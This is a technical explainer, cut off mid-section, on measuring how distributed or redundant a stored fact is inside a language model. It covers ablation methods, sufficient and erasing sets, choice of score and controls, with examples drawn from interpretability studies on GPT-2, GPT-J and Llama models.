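# Measuring how distributed a stored fact is inside a neural network

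## What it means for a fact to be spread out or stored redundantly

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network in small steps, and the network acquires facts in the process. For example, it continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". This answer depends on some of those numbers, but no programmer chose which ones. Researchers therefore have to measure how many it depends on, and whether others could produce the same answer if those were disabled. These measurements matter to anyone who wants to explain, correct or delete what a model has learned.

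In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A model counts as having the fact if it completes a prompt containing the subject and relation with the correct object. This is a thin notion of knowledge, but it lets experimenters score the model's answers.

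### Layers, weights and activations

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model used in many of the founding experiments, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and it is the only part that moves information between tokens. The MLP block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the outputs of the block's neurons.

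Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the sum at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Addition makes backups possible because blocks in different layers can push the sum towards the same answer, and a later block receives only the total.

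Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes with those weights for one prompt, and they last only for that run. A fact is stored in the weights and retrieved through activations, and an experimenter can interfere with either. Overwriting the output of one MLP block during a run shows whether that run's answer depended on it. Setting some of the block's weights to zero changes every later run, including runs about other subjects. Meng and colleagues traced activations to find where recall passes through the network. They treated the location of storage as a separate hypothesis and tested it by rewriting weights in a single MLP block, for instance to make the network's output place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

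The usual account of recall comes mostly from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In the early layers, MLP blocks add information about the subject to the vector at its last token ("Tower", in the running example). That vector soon carries many attributes at once. When Geva and colleagues translated GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" into words, the top candidates included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Information about the relation also reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The extraction pattern appeared in about 70% of predictions,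 so even in these two models the account doesn't explain many of the correct answers.

It also fits some model families better than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the role of early MLP blocks in GPT models but found that the earliest attention blocks contribute more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that most facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need several layers, often with gaps between them, and that most also have an alternative route. Meng and colleagues had instead proposed that any one of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well.

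### Three properties that one number cannot hold

A component here is any part of the network that an experimenter can alter separately, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or a whole layer. "Distributed" can mean at least three things. *Spread* is the number of components that jointly carry one way of recalling the fact. *Redundancy* is the number of separate sets of components that can each produce the fact without the others. *Entanglement* is how far the components that carry the fact also carry other knowledge.

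Biologists drew similar distinctions long before anyone looked for facts in language models. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* uses "redundancy" for structurally identical parts with the same function, "degeneracy" for different parts that can do the same job, and "multifunctionality" for one part with several jobs. The difference between identical and non-identical backups matters less for a stored fact, since either keeps the answer available, so "redundancy" can cover both. Multifunctionality, which is close to entanglement, does need its own name. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes two sets of neurons that hold the same fact, while each may also hold a different additional fact. If they do, disabling both sets would remove the shared fact and damage the other two, which could not be predicted by counting backups.

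### A network with four components

A *sufficient set* is a set of components that is enough for the model to recall the fact when all other components are disabled. An *erasing set* is a set of components whose removal stops the model from recalling the fact.

Suppose a network has four components and can recall a fact only by using components 1 and 2 together or components 3 and 4 together. Removing any single component leaves one pair intact, so the network still recalls the fact. It also recalls the fact after losing {1,2} or {3,4}, because the other pair remains. Removing {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} or {2,4} breaks both pairs and erases the fact, so these four are the smallest erasing sets. Removing any three components also erases the fact, since one component alone is not enough.

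Suppose instead that recall needs all four components, so removing any one of them makes it fail. Someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that all four are essential in this network and none are essential in the other, although all four carry the fact in both.

| Recall needs | Components per route | Separate routes | Size of smallest erasing set | Fatal single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
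| component 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | component 1 |
| all four | 4 | 1 | 1 | any |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| any one of the four | 1 | 4 | 4 | none |

The smallest erasing set contains one component both when the fact is stored in a single component and when it needs all four, so the size of that set does not reflect the fourfold difference in spread. The number of components involved is 4 in each of the last three networks, so it does not measure redundancy. The table does not show entanglement because it does not record what else the components do.

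Something like the paired arrangement occurs in real models. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) extend an earlier finding, that pairs of neurons {a,b} and {c,d} can store the same fact, to groups of any size in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They count groups as storing the same fact only if activating any one group gives about the same probability of the right answer as activating them all, and activating none gives a far lower probability.

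*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements as logic gates. Components form an AND gate when the next component needs all of them, an OR gate when any one is enough, and an ADDER gate when their contributions sum, so that losing one weakens the result without destroying it. The paper shows that disabling components in an otherwise normal run can recover AND and ADDER gates in full but not OR gates, while restoring components in a run with corrupted input recovers OR and ADDER gates in full but not AND gates. The paired network is an OR gate fed by two AND gates, and both procedures miss it if the experimenter tests one component at a time. Removing one component changes nothing because the other pair takes over, and restoring one changes nothing because its partner is still missing. Only tests on groups of components reveal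 the structure, and there are many groups to test. A model with 48 layers has 1,128 pairs of layers and 17,296 triples, and dividing the layers into smaller components gives even more.

### An erasing set must hit every sufficient set

In each of the four-component networks, removing a set of components erases the fact exactly when that set contains at least one member of every sufficient set. If a removal misses some sufficient set entirely, that set's components still work and can recall the fact. If it includes a member of every sufficient set, the remaining components are not sufficient to recall the fact.

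Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a version of this for neural networks in general. They call sufficient sets "circuits" and erasing sets "blocking sets", and show that the smallest set that hits every circuit is a smallest blocking set, and the smallest set that hits every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, though modern solvers often manage it in practice. In experiments on small image classifiers, they collected blocking sets of up to three components and computed the smallest set that hit them all. The size of that set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, a simpler greedy search had already found a circuit of exactly that size.

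The rule gives two bounds on the size of a stored fact's smallest erasing set. If an experimenter finds k sufficient sets, no two of which share a component, every erasing set must include at least one component from each, so it has at least k members. If the experimenter also finds an erasing set with m members, the smallest one has at most m. In the paired network, the two pairs give k = 2 and the set {1,3} gives m = 2, so the smallest erasing set has exactly two members, and the experimenter can establish this without trying every combination. The lower bound also rules out any claim to have deleted a fact by changing fewer than k components, because such a change leaves at least one sufficient set untouched.

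Overlap between routes complicates the count. If a fact can be recalled through components {1,2} or {1,3}, there are two routes, but removing component 1 closes both. If it can be recalled through {1,2}, {2,3} or {1,3}, no two routes are disjoint, so the lower bound on the number of removals needed to erase it is only 1. Yet erasing the fact takes two removals, because removing any one component leaves one route intact. A low count of disjoint routes therefore does not prove that a fact is easy to erase.

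### Where real networks break the rule

The first half of the argument assumes that a set of components that recalls the fact alone will still recall it when other components are also running. Hadad and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity. It fails in a network where some components push against the right answer.

Suppose the paired network has a fifth component. Each complete pair adds 1 to the score for "Paris", component 5 subtracts 1, and the model answers "Paris" whenever the total is above zero. The intact network scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and gives the answer. Removing component 1 lowers the score to 0, so {1} is an erasing set, even though it doesn't overlap {3,4}, which is sufficient with everything else disabled. The lower bound of 2 is therefore wrong for this network. Removing component 5 along with component 1 raises the score back to 1 and restores the fact, so a larger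 removal can undo the effect of a smaller one.

Hadad and colleagues give a purely logical example of the same thing, a six-part circuit in which three of the parts alone reproduce the correct output. Removing a particular one of those three makes the output wrong, and removing a second as well makes it correct again, because the two had been cancelling each other out.

Language models contain components that behave like the fifth one. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the final layer lowers the probability of correct factual answers in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 7B. That layer's attention heads add frequent tokens to the residual stream, and its MLP block steers the sum towards an average token of the training text. Counteracting this suppression made the models more confident in the right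 answers.

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, obtained a larger effect by deleting parts of weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition to split a matrix into components of decreasing strength, then removed the weak ones. Doing this in a single layer of GPT-J raised its accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts, from 13.3% to 24.1%, with no retraining. On many of the questions that the reduction fixed, the original model had answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". The gains were mostly on facts that were rare in the training data. So a model can store a fact that it produces only after part of its weights is removed, and a test that treats failure to produce a fact as a sign that the fact is absent can miss it.

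A stricter definition of a sufficient set can restore the hitting rule. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to agree with the full model for all values of the outside components within a specified range, and they prove that monotonicity then holds under certain conditions on that range. In the five-component network, {3,4} no longer qualifies, because it fails when component 5 is active, and {1,2} no longer qualifies either. Only sets that contain all four positive components pass. No two of these sets are disjoint, so the lower bound falls to 1, which is correct. The stricter test is much harder to run, and Hadad and colleagues had to certify it with verification software that does not yet scale to large models. For a language model, it is therefore safer to assume that the hitting rule is approximate and to test combined removals directly instead of deducing their effect.

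### The effective number of components

Removals in real networks seldom give a clean yes or no. One component accounts for much of the effect, a few others for some, and a long tail for almost nothing. Counting the components above a threshold makes the result depend on the threshold. A common alternative is the effective number of components. Divide each component's effect by the sum of all the effects to get its share p, then compute

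effective number = 1 / (sum of p²)

If four components have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the effect, the squared shares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and 1 / 0.30 is about 3.3. Four equal shares would give 4, and a single component with the whole effect would give 1. Physicists call this quantity the participation ratio. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning (2026)* applies it to a model's next-token probabilities and traces it to Anderson's work on whether an electron in a disordered crystal stays on a few sites or spreads over many.

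Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, apply the formula to effects inside Google's Gemma-2-2B. They break one layer's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector as a combination of entries from a long dictionary, and estimate how much each feature influences the output on general text. As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of features above a fixed threshold rose from 328 to 1,427, while the effective number stayed near 280. This stability makes the measure attractive, though the result concerns a whole layer's effects on general text, not one fact.

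The formula measures spread only when the effects used to compute the shares are meaningful. When recall needs all four components, removing any one of them prevents recall entirely, so the shares are equal and the formula correctly gives 4. In the paired network, removing any one component has no effect, so there are no shares to compute. With real data, the effects would be small and noisy instead of exactly zero, and the formula would still give a plausible number, because effects of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 also give 3.3. An effective number should therefore be reported with the size of the total effect.

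Components that suppress the answer can also distort the effective number, because their shares are negative. Signed shares of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8 add up to 1 but give an effective number of 0.44, less than one component. Sarkar and Deka avoid this by using absolute values, but this counts a component that works against the answer in the same way as one that supports it. The effective number also depends on what counts as a component, so splitting every component into two equal halves doubles it. The same fact may have an effective number of 3 when measured in layers and 300 when measured in neurons.

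## Choosing the fact, the prompts and the score

Before removing anything, an experimenter has to decide which fact to study, how to prompt for it, how to score the answer and what to count as a component. Each choice can change how distributed the fact appears, even in the same network.

A suitable fact has a single answer that is hard to guess. For this reason, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The intact model must also recall the fact, because otherwise damaging the model can't reduce its recall. *KLoB* (Ju, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that locate facts, includes only facts that Llama 2 7B completed correctly.

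### Why one wording is not enough

In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to several wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing corrupts the subject in the prompt, then restores activations from a normal run to see which ones bring the answer back. The method placed the Eiffel Tower fact at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". It placed the location of Seattle's Space Needle at layer 18 or 14, depending on the wording. These are a few hand-picked prompts from the demonstration of a software tool, so they show that wording can change the result but not how often it does. The results also tended to fall in a similar region of the network, so they are stronger evidence against naming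 one layer than against naming a range.

Another problem with the Space Needle prompts was that "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely tokens at layer 2 or 3. This was probably because both prompts ended in "downtown", a word that often goes with "Seattle". When the experimenters moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared that early. The other words in a prompt can therefore supply part of the answer without the subject. A simple way to check for this is to replace "Space Needle" with "building" and see whether "Seattle" still scores well.

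On a larger scale, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, took several wordings of each fact and listed the "knowledge neurons" for each wording, which are the MLP neurons that an attribution method credits most for the answer. They measured overlap as the share of listed neurons that appeared for more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts had low overlap according to all three attribution methods, averaging about 3%. Disabling the neurons found with one wording of such a fact gave an erasure score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. The overlap figures fit two explanations. Different wordings may use different routes to the fact, which would be redundancy, or the attribution methods may partly pick out neurons that process the wording.

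Larger structures seem to change less when prompts are reworded. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task, and found an average overlap of 0.80 between them when the prompts were paraphrased (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can test every prompt template. Both papers study tasks rather than single facts, but the same limit applies to a count of a fact's components, which is established only for the wordings tested.

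Wording can affect where a method locates a fact even if it hardly affects whether the model answers correctly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared two phrasings of each question across 13 models and found no significant difference in accuracy in any of 104 tests. But when the question was reversed to ask for the subject instead of the object, GPT-5's recall fell from 82.9% to 74% of the facts it could complete in their original context. A reversed question is therefore better treated as a separate test than as another paraphrase.

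### How the score can hide a gradual loss

To compute its next-token probabilities, the network first gives every token a number called a logit, then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. Experimenters derive several scores from these numbers:

- *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the right token is the likeliest. For one prompt it is simply pass or fail.
- *Rank* is the right token's position when all tokens are sorted by probability, with 1 at the top.
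- *Probability* is the probability of the right token.
- *Logit difference* is the right token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token, such as logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
- *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token in a text. A model that always gave the actual token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. It measures general language ability, so it serves as a control and not as a score for the fact.

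Suppose ten components each add 1 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", while the rest of the network favours "Rome" by 5.5. The intact difference is 4.5. If no other answer has a noticeable probability, removing components one after another gives these scores:

| Components removed | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Rank | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 1 | right |
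| 1 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | right |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 2 | wrong |

Removing four of the ten components leaves top-1 accuracy unchanged, which could be mistaken for redundancy. "Paris" stays the top answer only while at least six components remain, and ten components cannot form two separate groups of six, so there is no independent backup. The logit difference falls by the same amount with each removal. With a true backup, it could stay level until the backup was removed too.

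The pass-or-fail score also makes the fifth component look decisive, although all ten contribute equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of both errors in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Probability is graded, but it distorts the sizes of the contributions. The first removal lowers it by about 2 percentage points and the fifth by about 24. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, an Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium, the rank jumped around layer 15, while the probability jumped around layer 17 after only a modest rise in the logit difference. Someone looking for a single layer would therefore have chosen a different one with each score.

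Researchers generally prefer the logit difference to the probability because the residual stream is a sum. A component's contribution to that sum changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice matters. They ran GPT-2 XL on factual prompts whose subject had been replaced with a similar one, and restored MLP activations from the original run at different tokens. Restoring the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of restoring its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which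 tokens mattered more depended on the score.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that lower the score for the right name. After corruption, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to stand out from the rest, and one of the two was missed because it lowered it by only 0.022. Under a stronger corruption that left a probability of 0.0005, neither head could be detected using probability, but both could be detected using the logit difference, which can fall below zero. This is a serious problem for studying stored facts, because components that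 suppress the answer can break the rule that an erasing set must share a component with every sufficient set.

The logit difference depends on the chosen wrong answer, so a comparison with "Rome" won't detect that a model has switched to "Lyon". It can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. Top-1 accuracy remains useful at the end of an investigation for checking whether the model still gives the correct answer.

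### Controls for damage that has nothing to do with the fact

A falling score shows that a removal did damage, but the damage may not be specific to the fact. Controls separate the possibilities:

| Control | Example | What it rules out if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation, other subject | the Colosseum is in Rome | loss of the ability to give locations |
| Same subject, other relation | the Eiffel Tower is made of iron | loss of the subject as a whole |
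| Same object, other subject | the Louvre is in Paris | loss of the ability to produce "Paris" |
| General text | perplexity on encyclopedia articles | general damage to the model |
| Equal number of random components | neurons from the same layers | that any removal of this size would erase the fact |

In the first four rows, the model passes if removing the chosen components barely changes its score. In the last row, it passes if it still recalls the original fact after the random components are removed.

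*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows how attribution can mislead without similar facts for comparison. It repeated the original knowledge-neuron method on 20 unrelated prompts, with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons were each among the 20 most credited for at least 16 of the prompts, so they could hardly be specific to any one fact. Setting the 20 most credited neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Anyone who tested only "Paris" and relied on attribution alone could have reported that these neurons store the fact.

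The control with the same subject detects entanglement between facts about that subject. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found that a few neurons in early layers often serve as access points to an entity across many relations, though not for every entity. Disabling such a neuron for the Eiffel Tower would stop the model from recalling the tower's location and much else about it, and a test of the location alone would not reveal the other losses.

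Tests on general text can show that an apparently successful erasure damaged the model. Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts from Llama 3 8B, however they were worded, by disabling every neuron found with any wording. For facts with low overlap between the neurons found with different wordings, the erasure score on other wordings rose from 0.04 to 0.40. But perplexity more than doubled, and the score for preserving unrelated answers fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

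Random components should match the chosen ones in type and layer as well as number, and ideally in how active they are on the prompt, since removing neurons that are silent anyway proves little. Control facts need matching too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that localisation tends to look sharper for facts that a model recalls with high confidence. It also divides each effect by the gap available for that fact:

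share restored = (restored score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

This makes facts with different starting scores comparable, though a very small gap makes the share unstable.

Locating methods need a baseline for overlap as well. If two wordings of a fact share 60% of their selected neurons, that is only weak evidence of consistency when unrelated facts share 50%. Ju and colleagues therefore subtract the general overlap and divide by the largest value that difference could take, which in this example gives (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They also run the methods on sentences of random words, where a sound method should spread its scores more evenly because there is no fact to find.

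### What counts as one component

The unit affects a fact's apparent share of the network as well as the count. GPT-2 XL's 48 layers contain 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 MLP neurons. If a fact depends on 30 of those neurons, spread over three layers, it involves 6% of the layers but only 0.01% of the neurons. Each neuron has 1,600 incoming and 1,600 outgoing weights, so the same fact involves up to 96,000 weights, or 0.006% of the network's total. A count of attention heads would be zero, because heads contain no MLP neurons.

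The choice of unit also affects how much redundancy a test finds. If two groups of neurons in one layer can each produce the answer, a neuron-level test can find both routes, but removing the whole layer disables both and suggests that there was only one. Coarse units also tend to make entanglement look worse, since a layer carries far more unrelated knowledge than a few of its neurons.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that features learned by sparse autoencoders are better than neurons for analysing knowledge, so the neuron may not be the natural small unit either. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse components and then refining, which takes less computation than testing every neuron but can miss routes that coarse tests merge. Counts from two studies are comparable only if they use the same unit, and reporting a share of the total does not remove the need to name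 that unit.

### Facts that a model does not state

The GPT-J experiment with reduced weight matrices suggested that a model can store facts that it does not output. To measure how common this is, Gekhman and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones and defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, a simple classifier trained to judge answers from the model's activations. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, with up to 1,000 sampled answers per question.

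One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW", which makes an engine called B58, a probability of 0.76. The two right answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Output probability ranked the right answer higher in three of them, for a score of 0.375, and the probe did so in all eight. Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

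Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, and half of those answers were wrong. Yet the difference between its "yes" and "no" logits ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to less than one point. These were synthetic logic problems, and Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with graded output scores, so the result does not account for the gap they found. But it shows that a probe should outperform the logits, not just the printed answer, before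 anyone calls knowledge hidden.

A probe may also pick up how easy a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that one model's activations predicted another model's correctness about as well as the other model's own activations did. On factual questions, a model's own activations had a consistent advantage, of about 5%, only where one model was right and the other was wrong.

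Behavioural evidence supports the basic point without a probe. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95–98% of the tested facts when given the text that originally preceded them, but could not recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward three models for correct answers about other facts. Afterwards, the models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions they had got wrong in all 128 earlier samples. Some of these answers may be better guesses, but the reinforcement learning data did not contain the facts.

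A wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence that a fact is absent, whether or not someone has tried to remove it. It is safer to say that the fact was "not recalled under these prompts". Calling it absent requires showing that the model also fails on graded scores, in repeated samples and in contexts that make recall easier. Even then, further training might bring the fact back.

### What to fix and report in advance

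Choosing among scores or wordings after seeing the results makes it easy to find whichever pattern one expected. An experimenter should settle the following before the first removal:

- the model version, the fact, and the intact model's score on it
- all wordings, including some kept back for the final test
- one main graded score, the wrong answers it uses, and the threshold for calling the fact silenced
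- the control facts, the general text and how much damage to each is acceptable
- the unit of counting, and how many sets of random components to compare
- the extra tests that the model must fail before anyone calls the fact absent

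## Removing components one at a time and in growing groups

Ablation tests whether a fact depends on a component by replacing the component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. The choice of value can change the result, but the logic of removing one component or many is the same.

Removing a single component often has little effect on a network's recall of facts. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) disabled one layer at a time in versions of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell by at most 10–30%, while removing a critical layer cut performance on mathematics by 60–80%. Most facts may have backups in other layers, or each fact may depend on a single layer, with different facts depending on different layers, so that each removal affects only some of them. An average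 over many facts cannot distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to follow one fact while removing more and more of the network.

### Drawing an ablation curve

An ablation curve plots recall of the fact against the number of components removed. Drawing one takes four steps:

1. Rank the components, for example by how far the logit difference falls when each one is missing.
2. Remove the top component, then the top two, then the top three, and measure the logit difference each time.
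3. Repeat the removals in several random orders.
4. Repeat the ranked removals on control facts and general text.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses a practical version of this procedure. It removes 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and 32 attention heads, and so on at widening intervals until none are left, then compares the result with removal in five random orders. Each random order stays fixed, so every set of removed heads contains the previous set, as in the ranked curve. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also removes components in the reverse of its ranked order. If the reversed curve falls as fast as the forward one, the ranking gives no information about importance.

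A steep fall in recall can mean either that a few components carry the fact and have no backup, or that recall needs many components at once, so losing any of them is enough. Removing components in random order helps distinguish the two. Recall falls immediately if every component is needed, but if only a few matter, the first removals usually miss them. If recall of the control facts falls just as steeply, the removals have damaged something more general.

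If recall barely drops as more components are removed, other components may also be able to supply the fact, or the ranking may have put the wrong components first. If the ranking is wrong, removing components in random or reverse order may lower recall sooner.

A curve that stays level and then drops suggests that backups kept the fact available until the last one was removed. This shape is evidence of backups only if it appears in the logit difference, since top-1 accuracy can produce the same shape without any backups.

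Averaging over prompts can hide what happens on individual ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed experts from OLMoE-1B-7B. Experts are parallel MLP blocks, and the model selects a few of them for each token. After five removals in layer 15, the average prediction error had risen by 0.35, compared with at most 0.08 in the other layers tested. This sharp rise came from a small minority of predictions. Even after seven removals, the median increase was below 0.02, while the error at the worst-affected 5% of positions had risen by at least 2.6.

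### Why the order of removal matters

The network in the earlier example can recall a fact through components 1 and 2 together or components 3 and 4 together. Removing components 1, 2 and 3 in that order takes three steps to lose the fact, but removing 1 and then 3 takes only two, because component 2 is already useless without component 1.

In a random order, the second removal breaks the other pair two times out of three. Average recall over many random orders is therefore 100% after one removal, 33% after two and 0% after three. The averaged curve declines gradually even though the loss is sudden in every order, so it helps to plot the orders separately as well.

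One remedy is to rank the remaining components again after each removal. *RAP* (2025), a method for shrinking language models while they run, does this because scoring every block once in the full model makes the removals look less harmful than they are. In the paired network, re-ranking after removing component 1 would put 3 and 4 first, since losing either would now erase the fact. With a third pair, 5 and 6, re-ranking would not help at the second step, because no second removal could erase the fact and the experimenter would have to guess which component to remove.

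The first point at which recall fails gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest erasing set. Recall can improve again as more components are removed. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on name completion, as in the earlier sentence about John and Mary. Disabling all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than disabling only the 26 heads of the known circuit for the task. If those 26 heads were removed first, the curve would end above its lowest point.

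### Comparing single effects with the joint effect

A curve shows when recall fails, but a simpler comparison can show how the removed components depend on each other. The experimenter removes each component alone, adds up the effects, and compares the sum with the effect of removing them all together. If an effect of 1 means that the model loses the fact, the four-component networks give:

| Recall needs | Removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
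|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| all four | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, the sum is below the joint effect because each removal alone leaves a working route, which indicates redundancy. In the third row, the sum is above the joint effect because either removal alone does all the damage, which indicates joint dependence. Equal values suggest that the contributions add up, except in cases like the second row, where both removed components belong to the same route and the test misses the backup.

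Comparing the sum of single effects with the joint effect is reliable only on a score to which components contribute additively. In the earlier example with ten equal components, removing one lowers the probability of "Paris" by about 2 percentage points, so five single effects add up to about 9. Removing all five together lowers it by 61 points, nearly seven times the sum, although the network has no backup components. On the logit difference, the sum and the joint effect are both 5, which correctly indicates no interaction.

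Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of the comparison:

joint effect = sum of single effects + sum of interactions

Every group of two or more removed components has an interaction. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two single effects. For a larger group, it is the part of the joint effect that the single effects and the interactions of smaller groups within it don't explain. Ten components have 1,013 such groups. Testing only pairs requires fewer measurements but can mislead. In the paired network, the pair interactions among all four components add up to 4, but removing all four has a joint effect of 1. Interactions among three or four components account for the difference.

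Stored facts can show the redundant pattern. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* searched for it in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT. The search first discards neurons whose removal alone clearly lowers the probability of the right answer. It then tests the rest in pairs and keeps the pairs whose joint removal lowers that probability a lot. With ten neurons, this takes at most 55 tests, instead of 1,024 for every subset. But it would miss a fact that any one of three neurons could supply, because removing any two would leave the third to supply it.

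Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, measured a larger discrepancy in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but that ratio compares it with the average individual drop rather than the sum. For a group of two, the joint drop would be about seven times the sum.

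Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups without testing every group. They first remove a set of components already known to matter, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining component. They tested this on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where three heads normally copy the right name to the output. Removing those three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

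The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed three other heads with a similar overall effect, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. The backups therefore responded to the loss of particular heads rather than to any disturbance of that size.

### Direct and total effect

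Self-repair occurs when later components make up for part of what an ablation removed. Measuring it requires two definitions of a component's importance.

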